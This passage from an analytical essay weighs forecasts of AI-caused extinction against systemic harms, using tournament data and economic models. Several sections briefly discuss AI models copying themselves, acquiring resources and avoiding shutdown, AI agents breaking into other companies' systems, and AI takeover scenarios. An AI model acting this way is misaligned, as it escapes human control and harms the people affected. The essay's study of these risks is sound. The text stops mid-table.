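I think that goes too far, because the totals depend heavily on F and G answering different questions. If they answered the same ones, their luck on ordinary events would cancel out, and a similar calculation gives roughly 100,000 forecasts under either score. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%. About five of these events would happen, whereas G's forecasts imply ten. A tournament made up entirely of rare events could therefore reveal G's error with about a thousand questions,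 a large but not absurd number.

Some evidence from geopolitics suggests that precision about rare events can be measured. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that sorting forecasts into a few broad categories made them less accurate, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman said the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

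But forecasts of a thousand rare geopolitical events would only test skill at forecasting geopolitics. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with a superb record on elections who predicts that aliens will land within a year, and they wouldn't believe him. They think AI extinction is similarly far from anything on which forecasters have proved themselves. The timescale is another obstacle. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) checked forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. On some questions the experts still beat simple base rates after 25 years, though they were much less accurate than over two years or less. Those questions concerned things like nuclear proliferation, which, unlike AI extinction, had a history. *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating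 rare events*, by Goodwin and Wright, reviewed methods including expert judgment, statistical models and prediction markets, and found fundamental weaknesses in all of them.

### Reasons to expect overestimates and underestimates

If a track record can't correct the numbers, the likely direction of error matters, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect overestimates. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and then work with others who agree. In the AI safety community, a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. The forecasting community overlaps with the effective altruism movement, and people who worry about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting. Since there is little evidence that could change anyone's mind, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the forecasts mostly reflect what people believed when they joined these communities.

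Scoring rules may also push small stated probabilities upward. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets a score of minus infinity, which no number of good forecasts can offset. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to report a probability toward the top of their range. The XPT didn't score its forecasts for 2100 this way, but people may bring the habit from other tournaments.

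People can also overstate a probability out of modesty. In titotal's example, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years, because being 99% sure that it won't erupt seems arrogant. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his is about 700 times too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons to expect underestimates, but find them less persuasive and leave them out. They argue that the burden of proof lies with people who use high estimates to justify restricting AI. That is reasonable in an argument about restrictions, but it doesn't help someone who ranks extinction below other harms because its probability is low. That ranking depends on the estimate not being too low.

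Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can produce an estimate that is too low. In 2015, Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, assuming he had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. Trump won, and titotal thinks the most likely mistake was overlooking how the stages were connected, because a candidate who survives the early ones is probably strong enough to survive the later ones. The 2023 skeptics argued that many things must go wrong before AI kills everyone, and they could be making the same mistake. If developers have already lost control of a superintelligence, safeguards are probably weak in general, which makes the remaining steps more likely.

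There is also normalcy bias, the assumption that the future will resemble the present. The skeptics expected the world to change slowly, which is often right, but the same expectation leads people not to prepare for floods.

The most general problem with a very low number is that the reasoning behind it may be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Bostrom on this point, and take it as further proof that the forecasts are guesses. It also limits how low a careful guess can go. Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is mistaken, in which case the risk is 5%. The overall probability is then about

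$$1\% \times 5\% = 0.05\%$$

or 500 times what the argument gives. To keep an overall credence near one in a million, someone who accepts the 5% would have to be more than 99.99% sure of the argument. Few arguments about future technology deserve that.

### The 2025 accuracy check

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well on them. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which isn't statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend.

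Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Achieved score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Achieved score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
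| Achieved score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad gold was 2035, ten years later than AI achieved it. All four forecasts underestimated AI progress, though the miss on the gold alone would prove little, because a well-calibrated forecaster sees a 2.3% event happen about once in every 43 tries. The forecasters didn't underestimate technology in general, since both groups were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen and the capture of carbon dioxide from the air.

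Checking forecasts on the XPT's own questions removes one argument for preferring the lower estimates of extinction. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) favors superforecasters over experts on biological catastrophe, partly because of what it calls scant evidence about their records. That evidence includes a 2023 survey by Rhys, in which superforecasters were better than academics at giving ranges for the effects of development programs. They had no such advantage on the XPT's questions. The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about long-run risks.

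Because of the same result, we can't conclude that the worried experts were right. They were less surprised by AI progress, but a person can predict benchmark scores well and still be wrong about whether AI will kill anyone. The two sides also gave similar answers to many of the XPT's short-run questions, so the outcomes of those questions in 2025 don't help us decide which side to believe about 2100. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

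### Medians and means

A few high answers put the 2023 skeptics' final mean (0.46%) far above their median (0.12%). Something similar can happen inside one person's head. Suppose extinction requires three steps, and she is unsure whether each has a 10% or a 90% chance, with both equally plausible and the steps unrelated. There are eight equally likely combinations:

| Steps with a 90% chance | Number of combinations | Resulting risk |
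|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 72.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

The risk is below 1% in half of these combinations, but the mean risk is 12.5%, and most of that comes from the worst combination.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, relies on this pattern. Its author surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, whose direct estimates of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI averaged 23.2%. After he modeled the uncertainty in each step, his best estimate was about 1.6%, and he concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. He warns that "means are misleading" here. That is true if the aim is to find out what kind of world we live in, because a plan for the average risk may suit neither a safe world nor a dangerous one.

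However, we need the mean to calculate an expected loss. In the three-step example, the expected number of deaths is 12.5% of the population, and someone who used the median would leave out most of it. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that scoring rules lead a forecaster with a wide range of beliefs to report the mean of that range, although the median may be closer to what we intuitively call a "true belief". For comparing harms by expected loss, though, the mean is the right number to report.

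Averaging across people is less straightforward because it treats every member of the group as equally likely to be right, and one answer can move the mean of a small group a lot. At least one of the 11 skeptics ended at 2%. Without that person, the mean would have been about 0.31%, a third lower. Forecasting researchers often prefer medians because a single careless answer affects them less, and on the resolved XPT questions, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasters. A skeptic checking her own ranking needs only her own credence, but someone borrowing the skeptics' view for an expected-loss comparison should probably start from the mean and check how much it depends on the top one or two answers.

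### Have the 2022 and 2023 figures aged?

AI has advanced faster than the superforecasters expected, but the skeptics' answers from 2023 suggest that progress alone wouldn't have changed their estimates of extinction much. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them how they would revise their forecasts of existential catastrophe if various things happened by 2030. If AI solved novel mathematical problems, which the median skeptic thought 20% likely, the median forecast would be 0.12% instead of 0.10%. The main coding milestone made no difference to the forecast.

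Many skeptics expected AI to become dangerously powerful only after 2100. One said his view would differ substantially if the question were about the 22nd century or later. If AI is developing at least ten years earlier than expected, some of the danger he placed after 2100 falls in this century, whether or not a particular milestone would have changed his answer.

Evidence of dangerous behavior was supposed to matter more. The crux about METR's evaluations would be met if an evaluator found that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown "in the wild".

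| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an evaluator concludes this by the end of 2030 | 1% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 if so | 1% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 if not | 0.10% | 22.78% |

Such a finding would raise the median skeptic's forecast tenfold, to 1%. Almost nothing else on the list would raise it further. Even if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events before 2030, the forecast would rise only to 1.3%.

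The evidence from 2026 goes some way toward meeting the condition but doesn't clearly meet it. AI agents have broken into other companies' systems, which bears on whether they can gain access to resources outside a test. But the condition requires an evaluator to conclude that an AI has all three abilities together, and breaking into a computer falls far short of keeping a copy of yourself running while people try to shut it down. Skeptics may also read these incidents differently, as LeCun did when he blamed badly designed sandboxes. Rosenberg and colleagues anticipated that someone who thinks dangerous AI very unlikely may expect the condition, if it is ever met, to be met only in some technical and fairly harmless way.

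Partial evidence can still change a forecast by making the condition more likely. Suppose a skeptic with the median answers now sees a 30% chance, instead of 1%, that an evaluator will reach this conclusion by 2030. If she keeps her two conditional forecasts, her overall probability becomes

$$0.3 \times 1\% + 0.7 \times 0.10\% = 0.37\%$$

which is more than three times where she started. The 30% is invented, and no real skeptic need have held exactly this pair of medians. The conditional forecasts are also shaky. Participants answered a slightly different version of the question in about ten minutes instead of an hour, and there the median skeptic gave 0.25% if the condition was met and 0.15% if it wasn't. With those figures, the same change of mind would take her only to 0.18%.

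## Are the stated probabilities above the caps?

Some of the stated probabilities are above the caps and some aren't. For those in the middle, the answer depends on whose lives a skeptic counts and when she expects the danger. The four caps calculated earlier all assume the same hypothetical harm, a loss of 1% of everyone's well-being. If the harm lasts for life and extinction would be immediate, the cap is 1%. If the harm lasts ten years, the cap is 0.67% for extinction at an unknown date this century and 0.25% for immediate extinction. Counting ten centuries of future people as well lowers the 0.25% cap to 0.011%.

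Each entry below is a stated probability divided by a cap. Anyone whose result is above 1 can't rank the systemic harm first by expected loss.

| Stated probability | Who gave it | Lifelong harm (cap 1%) | Ten-year harm, later extinction (cap 0.67%) | Ten-year harm, immediate extinction (cap 0.25%) | Ten-year harm, future people counted (cap 0.011%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Marcus in 2025; the median AI expert in the XPT | 3 | 4.5 | 12 | 270 |
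| 1% | Upper limit of 15's "below 1%" | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 90 |
| 0.38% | The median superforecaster in the XPT | 0.38 | 0.57 | 1.5 | 34 |
| 0.12% | The median skeptic in 2023 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 11 |
| 0.01% | Upper limit usually listed for LeCun | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.04 | 0.9 |

A 3% probability of extinction is above every cap, so the ranking fails. It would hold only if a systemic harm lowered everyone's well-being by more than 3% for life. Developer 15 puts the probability below 1%, which is under the 1% cap, but we can't tell from this upper limit whether it is also under the other three.

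The superforecasters' 0.38% is above the 0.25% cap but below the 0.67% and 1% caps. If the 1% loss of well-being lasted 16 years instead of ten, the lowest cap would rise above 0.38% and the ranking would hold. If future people count, the ranking would hold only if the systemic harm took about a third of everyone's well-being for a decade, which seems closer to the harm from a world war than from a bad labor market.

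The 2023 skeptics' 0.12% is above the cap only when future people are counted. A figure just under 0.01% is below every cap, but it is only about a tenth below the one that counts future people, and forecasters are known to make much larger errors than that. If LeCun meant his comparison with an asteroid literally, his probability would be about a hundredth of that same cap.

The middle half of the superforecasters gave probabilities from nearly zero to about 1%, so roughly a quarter of them were above the 0.67% cap, and another quarter may have been below all four caps. The 2023 skeptics' mean suits an expected-loss comparison better than their median does. That mean, 0.46%, exceeds the same caps as 0.38% does.

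### When the danger comes

A probability of 0.38% is above the cap in only one of the two columns, immediate extinction and later extinction. The later column fits the superforecasters' forecast better, because their median for extinction by 2050 was only 0.03%, which leaves 0.35% for the second half of the century.

Suppose again that the remaining lifetimes of people now alive are spread evenly between 0 and 80 years. Extinction before 2050 would then cost the average person about 29 years of life, and extinction between 2050 and 2100 about 7. The expected loss per person is

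$$0.0003 \times 29 + 0.0035 \times 7.3 \approx 0.034 \text{ years}$$

or a little under two weeks. The ten-year systemic harm costs each person 0.1 years, which is more than five weeks. A superforecaster with exactly these two answers could therefore rank the systemic harm first with room to spare, and her cap would be about 1.1%.

If she counts everyone alive when extinction happens, the cap of about 0.2% applies instead, and her 0.38% is nearly twice that. So two people with the same forecast, dates and view of systemic harms can rank the two problems differently because only one of them thinks a child born in 2070 matters as much as one born in 2020.

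### If money goes further on one problem

These comparisons consider only the size of the problems. For someone deciding where to spend the next dollar, a tenfold difference in tractability changes the result in most rows.

| Stated probability | Caps exceeded if money works equally well on both | If it removes a ten times larger share of the systemic harm | If it removes a ten times larger share of the extinction risk |
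|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | All four | Two | All four |
| 1% | Three, and level with the fourth | One | All four |
| 0.38% | Two | One | All four |
| 0.12% | One | One, barely | All four |
| 0.01% | None | None | One |

If systemic harms have the advantage, even someone who puts the probability of extinction at 1% can give the next dollar to the systemic harm, unless she counts future generations. The 2023 skeptics' 0.12% exceeds every cap, including the one for lifelong harm, if extinction risk has the advantage instead.

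Forecasters didn't state a view on tractability when they answered these questions, and there is little evidence on whether tractability favors spending on extinction risk. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020 and had about 400 people working on AI alignment in 2022, a number they say has surely grown. Budgets that small suggest that good projects were still going unfunded, which favors spending on extinction risk. But spending can also be low because nobody knows which projects would reduce the risk.

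The superforecasters' 0.38% passes the 0.25% test if money removes just over one and a half times as large a share of the systemic harm as of the extinction risk. If future people are counted, the share would have to be 34 times as large.

### Expected deaths

With 8.2 billion people now alive, a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 31 million expected deaths. A 0.12% chance means about 10 million, and a 0.01% chance about 0.8 million. These are probability-weighted averages, not forecasts of how many people will die. Someone who puts the chance at 0.38% thinks AI almost certainly won't cause extinction, and the 31 million comes entirely from the small chance that it will.

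The ten-year systemic harm amounts to 820 million lost life-years, equivalent to about 20 million deaths at 40 life-years per death. That is why the superforecasters and the 2023 skeptics fall on opposite sides of the 0.25% cap.

Covid-19 is a useful comparison because its deaths were counted as they happened. Jones uses the website Worldometer's total of more than 7 million deaths worldwide, which is probably too low, since many countries missed deaths. In expected deaths, the superforecasters' 0.38% is equivalent to more than four such pandemics by 2100, or one every 17 or 18 years. The skeptics' 0.12% is equivalent to about one and a half, and 0.01% to roughly a ninth of one. Covid also killed mostly older people, whereas extinction would kill everyone, so if extinction comes soon, its victims would lose more years of life on average.

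In the United States, Covid killed about 1.3 million people, close to 0.4% of the population. A 0.38% chance of immediate extinction would give each American about the same chance of dying. The country gave up nearly 4% of its GDP during the pandemic, mostly because people cut back their own activity, though Jones doubts that this was the best amount. People can treat a risk of this size as urgent, but in the pandemic they could see hospitals filling up. A forecast about 2100 with the same number of expected deaths doesn't produce the same response.

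### Mismatches between the forecasts and the ranking

The forecasters gave probabilities for extinction from any AI cause. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment separately, so a reader could easily compare the systemic harms with each one alone. If the superforecasters' 0.38% splits evenly between misuse and misalignment, each accounts for 0.19%, which is below the 0.25% cap even though the total is above it. But splitting a danger into enough parts would bring every part below any cap. Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking covers the whole class of catastrophic risks, so the cap applies to the total. Someone who claims only that inequality matters more than misalignment can use the 0.19%.

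There is a smaller mismatch in the 2023 skeptics' 0.12%, which covers unrecoverable collapse of civilization as well as extinction. Collapse here means either that fewer than a million people survive, which is practically extinction for those now alive, or that world output stays below $1 trillion a year. At $500 per person, that output could support two billion people, so most of humanity would still have died. Even if half of the 0.12% were the chance of a collapse with two billion survivors, the expected deaths would equal those from a 0.105% chance of extinction. Using 0.105% instead of 0.12% would not change the result of any comparison in the first table.

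The definition also excludes outcomes in which an AI permanently takes control from humans but keeps them alive and the economy growing. Neither the XPT's question nor the 2023 one covers these outcomes. Whether they belong with extinction or with concentrated power, on the systemic side, is partly a matter of taste. A skeptic who puts them on the systemic side raises her cap, but she then has to include AI takeover among her worries.

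Catastrophes that fall short of extinction matter much more. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Taking away the 0.38% for extinction leaves 1.75% for catastrophes with survivors. (The two medians may belong to different people, so this is approximate.) If each of these catastrophes killed only the minimum of 10%, the combined expected loss would be equivalent to an extinction probability of

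$$0.38\% + 0.1 \times 1.75\% \approx 0.56\%$$

This total is almost 50% higher than the figure for extinction alone. It is more than twice the 0.25% cap but below the 0.67% cap. The catastrophes would probably kill more than the minimum on average, though. If they killed 17% of people on average, the total would pass the 0.67% cap, and at 36% it would pass the 1% cap.

Accounting for dates lowers the superforecasters' expected loss less for catastrophe than for extinction. They put about a third of their probability of catastrophe before 2050, compared with less than a tenth of their probability of extinction, so more of the victims would be people alive today. If each catastrophe killed 10% of humanity, the minimum in the definition, including catastrophes would raise the date-adjusted expected loss per person from 0.034 to about 0.062 years. That is still less than the 0.1 years lost to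 the ten-year systemic harm. The expected loss would exceed 0.1 years if the average catastrophe killed nearly a quarter of humanity.

For the 2023 skeptics, the addition changes the result. Their median for AI killing more than 60% of humans within five years was 1%, as Rosenberg and colleagues found. If that 1% includes the 0.12% for existential catastrophe, another 0.88% remains for disasters that kill at least 60% and leave survivors who can recover:

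$$0.12\% + 0.6 \times 0.88\% \approx 0.65\%$$

| Group | Stated figure | With smaller catastrophes added, at least | Compared with the 0.25% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | 0.56% | Above before and after |
| Skeptics, 2023 | 0.12% | 0.65% | Below before, above after |

The skeptics' figure rises from half the cap to more than two and a half times it, and almost reaches the 0.67% cap as well. It also rises above the superforecasters' figure, partly because the skeptics were asked about the deaths of 60% of humanity and the superforecasters about 10%. The lower threshold implies a smaller minimum death toll, so the superforecasters' minimum is probably further below their expected loss than the skeptics' minimum is below theirs.

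I would give this adjusted figure more weight than the 0.12%, at least for a ranking like Narayanan and Kapoor's, which puts systemic harms above catastrophic risks in general. A skeptic whose ranking mentions only extinction can ignore it. It also makes little difference to someone who counts future generations, because humanity could recover from these disasters. They add only about a fifth to her expected loss from the 0.12%, which was already far above her cap.

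### What a social planner would pay

Economists have asked how much it would be worth paying to remove the risk altogether, and one of their models has a scenario built to match the superforecasters. Growiec and Prettner imagine a benevolent social planner who decides on behalf of humanity. In their model, transformative AI arrives with probability $p_1$ and takes over the important decisions with probability $p_2$. It is misaligned from the start with probability $p_3$, and people then die out immediately. If it starts out aligned, there is a probability $p_4$ that it can't correct its goals when circumstances change, which leads to extinction later. After a takeover, people are safe only if the AI is both aligned and able to correct its goals, so the total is

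$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1 p_2 \left[1 - (1 - p_3)(1 - p_4)\right]$$

In the scenario called "Nothing Ever Changes", $p_1$ is 20% and each of the others is 10%, which gives 0.38%. Growiec and Prettner chose these values to reproduce the total and warn readers not to attribute them to the forecasters. The XPT participants may well have reached the same number differently. For instance, the 2023 skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100, which is hard to reconcile with a $p_1$ of 20%.

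In this scenario, the planner would give up 93.9% of humanity's consumption every year, forever, to live in a world where AI is certainly safe. This figure assumes that a takeover would speed up economic growth to 30% a year, that the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, and that the delayed extinction comes after 50 years.

However, the model's clock starts at the moment of takeover. By then, the events with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ have already happened, and the remaining chance of doom is

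$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = 19\%$$

So 93.9% is the price of removing a 19% risk. Growiec and Prettner use the same price for a scenario based on Elon Musk's estimates, with a 15% probability of doom, because the two scenarios differ only in the probability of a takeover.

The model can also give a price in advance. It uses logarithmic utility for these calculations, which means that losing a given percentage of consumption hurts equally at every level of wealth. The planner can therefore weight the loss by the 2% chance that a takeover happens at all. A planner who gives up 93.9% keeps 6.1%, so

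$$-\ln(0.061) \times 0.02 \approx 0.056 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1 - e^{-0.056} \approx 5.4\%$$

The price of removing the 0.38% risk is about 5.4% of consumption a year if the takeover would happen immediately, and less if it would happen decades from now. That is still an enormous sum, but it is far below 93.9%.

The same correction matters even more for the scenario based on LeCun, where it lowers what the planner would pay from about 25% of consumption a year to about 0.14%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the planner would pay at least 10% even at LeCun's low estimate, and about 25% under their main assumptions about growth and discounting. But the 25% figure again applies after a takeover, when the remaining risk is about 2%, and the scenario gives a takeover only a 0.5% chance. The 0.14% figure is what the planner would pay in advance.

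### The assumptions behind the price

The planner's attitude to risk depends on $\theta$, a number that measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Growiec and Prettner also ask what risk of immediate extinction at takeover the planner would accept in exchange for 30% growth, when the alternative is ordinary growth and no takeover.

| Value of $\theta$ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
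|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

When $\theta$ is 1 or less, life can keep getting better without limit as people grow richer, so a planner will accept a high risk of death in exchange for growth. Above 1 there is a limit, and wealth can't make up for much risk. Growiec and Prettner consider 1.5 realistic and use it to get their cap of 0.28%. (One passage in their paper misprints this as 0.0028%.) The superforecasters' 0.38% isn't comparable with this cap, because it is the chance of doom before anyone knows whether a takeover will happen.

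The low limit also depends on the assumed starting level of consumption, which the model measures as a multiple of what people need to survive. The published results fit a starting level of about 47,000 times subsistence. For an American who consumes $56,000 a year, that would put subsistence at little more than a dollar a year. With $\theta$ at 1.5, this person already has 99.5% of the highest possible well-being, so no amount of growth could justify even a 0.5% risk of death. If current consumption were 100 times subsistence, the limit would be about 6%. The price for removing the superforecasters' 0.38% risk is much less sensitive to this assumption, and would only fall from 5.4% to about 4%.

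Both the limit and the price assume that a misaligned AI in control would kill everyone. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes economic work of this kind for assuming the harm without asking what incentives such an AI would have to help or hurt people. Skeptics who see no reason for an AI to want mass death would make the same objection. But the model also leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, which the XPT forecasters' estimates included.

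### Jones's model at the skeptics' figures

Jones adds something that a willingness to pay leaves out, which is how well the money works. He finds the share of GDP, $s$, at which another dollar spent on safety does exactly as much good as another dollar of consumption. With his baseline numbers, and $\delta$ for the risk of extinction, the best share satisfies approximately

$$e^{6.93s} = 6.93 \times 0.5 \times \delta \times 122 \times (1 - s)^2$$

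The 6.93 measures how effective a decade of spending is, and 0.5 is the share of the risk that spending can remove. A person's remaining life is worth 122 years of consumption. The left side grows with $s$ because the easiest reductions in risk come first, and the last term shrinks because giving up consumption hurts more when less is left.

For a 1% risk, this gives the 15.8% of GDP that Jones reports, and society would still face a 0.67% risk after spending it. For a 0.5% risk, the best share of GDP to spend is about half as large, 8.3%. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it is roughly 5%, and at the 2023 skeptics' 0.12%, it is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.24%, somewhat below the 0.33% from Jones's rough formula.

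That 0.24% is almost the same as the 0.25% cap, but this is a coincidence. Jones's threshold depends on how well safety spending works, while the cap depends on how bad the systemic harm is.

Jones's baseline also assumes that the danger arrives all at once in about ten years. The superforecasters put so little of their probability before 2050 that a planner who shares their forecasts and cares only about people now alive would spend nothing yet. In Jones's model, if the planner also counts a future generation as large as today's, even a 0.12% risk justifies spending several percent of GDP, provided the risk is also about ten years away.

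In Jones's simulations with uncertain inputs, the best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. But Jones drew the risk evenly from 0 to 2%, so most runs started from a probability well above those of the median superforecaster and the median skeptic. The 8.1% average therefore can't be used to work out what either of them should spend.

### Worth paying for and worth putting first

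A risk can justify a large budget and still rank below other problems. Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid Covid, assuming that it killed 0.44% of people. That was a reason to fight the pandemic, but it didn't show that Covid was worse than poverty or heart disease, because they didn't estimate what society would pay to avoid those. Similarly, Jones's AI model compares safety spending only with ordinary consumption, not with spending on other problems.

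Growiec and Prettner's planner doesn't consider systemic harms either. Their calculations set aside any aversion to inequality, and inequality is one of the main harms on Narayanan and Kapoor's list. They also count permanent human disempowerment as doom, which includes some of what a skeptic might call systemic harm.

These models can rank the two problems only if both are valued in the same way. In Growiec and Prettner's model, avoiding a permanent 1% loss of consumption is worth exactly 1% of consumption a year. Removing the 0.38% risk is worth about 5.4%, so a systemic harm would have to reduce everyone's consumption by more than 5.4% forever to take priority over extinction risk. A harm that reduced it by 1% could take priority only if the probability of doom were at most about 0.07%. That is far below the 1% cap for a lifelong loss of well-being, mainly because the model's planner counts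 an endless future in which growth makes survival more and more valuable.

A simpler comparison counts only people now alive and uses Jones's value of $10 million per American life. If extinction would be immediate, removing a 0.38% risk is worth $38,000 per person, a 0.12% risk $12,000, and a 0.01% risk $1,000. Losing 1% of consumption for ten years costs $5,600 per person. By this measure, even the 2023 skeptics' 0.12% is too high to rank that systemic harm above extinction. If AI instead cost the average American 3% of consumption for ten years, the loss would be $16,800, and a skeptic at 0.12% could rank it above extinction while still agreeing that removing the extinction risk was worth thousands of dollars per person.

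## Do skeptics who give low probabilities also give the risk low priority?

The comparisons so far take the probability from forecasters and the ranking from Narayanan and Kapoor. Nobody asked the forecasters to rank extinction against job losses or inequality, and Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability. To accuse someone of inconsistency, we need both a probability and a ranking from that person.

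Group results don't solve this problem, even when everyone answers both questions. In a group of 100 researchers, 60 might put the chance of extinction at 0.01% and rank it below systemic harms, while the other 40 put it at 5% and rank it first. The mean estimate would be about 2%, which is above all four caps in the worked example, yet most of the group would rank extinction below systemic harms. Someone who saw only those two results might conclude that the researchers contradict themselves, although none of them does.

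Yann LeCun comes close to having stated both a probability and a priority, and his lack of worry is consistent with the very low probability usually listed for him. People who give probabilities between about 0.1% and 3% are harder cases, and the little they have said about their priorities mostly doesn't fit the claim that they give the risk low priority.

### What the 2023 skeptics wrote

Several of the 11 skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose median forecast ended at 0.12%, said they took the risk seriously. One, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Gus, wrote that skeptics didn't consider the issues unimportant and that "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another called the overall risk low at a glance "but far too high considering the stakes". A third remark was that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, because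 both are "too damn high".

The skeptic with the alias Blake put the other group's name, "risk-concerned", in scare quotes because Blake was concerned too, and had landed among the skeptics only by giving extinction a far lower probability than some others did. Blake's forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.20%, so in this case the probability and the attitude toward the risk come from the same person. That forecast is below the 0.25% cap, so Blake could rank the ten-year systemic harm above immediate extinction, but not after counting ten centuries of future people. Blake didn't say in the remark whether Blake would rank them that way.

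These four remarks come from between two and four skeptics. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute one each to Gus and Blake, and the other two may or may not come from other people. They also write that "many skeptics" considered their own forecasts worryingly high, which suggests that the feeling was more common than the quotations alone establish. It was probably not universal. Claire, another of the 11, gave a probability of one in a billion, which amounts to about eight expected deaths, whereas Flint gave 1.10%, or about 90 million.

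Gus's remark also doesn't show whether Gus would worry about the median skeptic's 0.12%. If 1% is high, Gus starts to worry at some level at or below 1%, but that level could be above or below 0.12%. The remark about 60% of humanity dying applies more directly to the median skeptic, whose own forecast for that event was 1%. Taken literally, it implies the same response to every risk above a threshold, whereas expected loss rises with the probability. In Jones's spending model, for instance, the best share of GDP to spend on safety rises from about 16% at a 1% risk of extinction to roughly 48% at 25%.

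Inequality, surveillance and other systemic harms don't appear in any of the four remarks. A person can think the risk of extinction is much too high and still think something else is worse. The remarks also come from people who agreed to spend weeks on AI risk and were often talking to opponents who feared for everyone's lives. Forecasters who found the subject silly would have been less likely to take part.

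But a skeptic can give a low probability and still be seriously concerned, if the probability is low because they expect people to respond to the danger. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would be developed by 2100 but not widely deployed, because of coordinated human decisions, cost or some other reason, while the median concerned participant gave 4%. A skeptic who gives a low forecast because they expect society to hold back dangerous systems can't then use that forecast as a reason not to hold them back. A reader made a similar point about asteroids in a comment at AI as Normal Technology. If we were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the risk would be about zero, but it would be a mistake to stop deflecting them for that reason.

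### The skeptics' forecasts of other harms

The skeptics didn't rank systemic harms, but they did estimate the probability of something similar. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely it was that, by 2100, human misuse of AI would push average human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median skeptic said 4%, twice the concerned group's median of 2%. At least three-quarters of the concerned participants gave a probability below 4%.

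| Median probability by 2100 | Skeptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of AI causes a large fall in well-being | 4% | 2% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% |

The three extinction rows add up to 0.06% for the skeptics and 15.5% for the concerned group, though adding medians gives only approximate totals. By these totals, the skeptics thought the fall in well-being was more than 60 times as likely as extinction, while the concerned group thought extinction was nearly eight times as likely as the fall.

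These forecasts are the nearest thing to a ranking that we can get from the panel. Suppose, as an invented example, that the fall would take a quarter of everyone's well-being for ten years, or 2.5 life-years each. At the skeptics' 4%, the expected loss per person is

$$0.04 \times 2.5 = 0.1 \text{ life-years}$$

A 0.06% chance of immediate extinction means an expected loss of 0.024 life-years, and the skeptics' 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe means an expected loss of at most 0.048. Someone with these forecasts could put the systemic harm first without contradiction if it lasted more than about five years. For the concerned group, the same calculation gives an expected loss from extinction more than a hundred times that from the systemic harm.

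The skeptics' result doesn't extend to catastrophic risks in general. Adding their 1% forecast for AI killing more than 60% of humanity raises the expected loss to at least 0.26 life-years, more than twice the loss from the fall in well-being. Their forecasts can therefore support ranking this systemic harm above extinction, but they support Narayanan and Kapoor's broader ranking only if the fall lasts more than about 26 years.

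The skeptics' answers to a direct question about severe outcomes suggest similar worries. Their median probability that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or cause this kind of misery before 2100 was 7.6%. That is about 60 times their probability of existential catastrophe, so humanity would survive most of the harm they expected this century. They may well have cared about AI risk mainly because of harms short of extinction.

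### The lines in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay

Narayanan and Kapoor give no probability of their own, but in their July 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology they mention three levels of risk and say roughly what each would mean.

| Probability | Event | What they attach to it |
|---|---|---|
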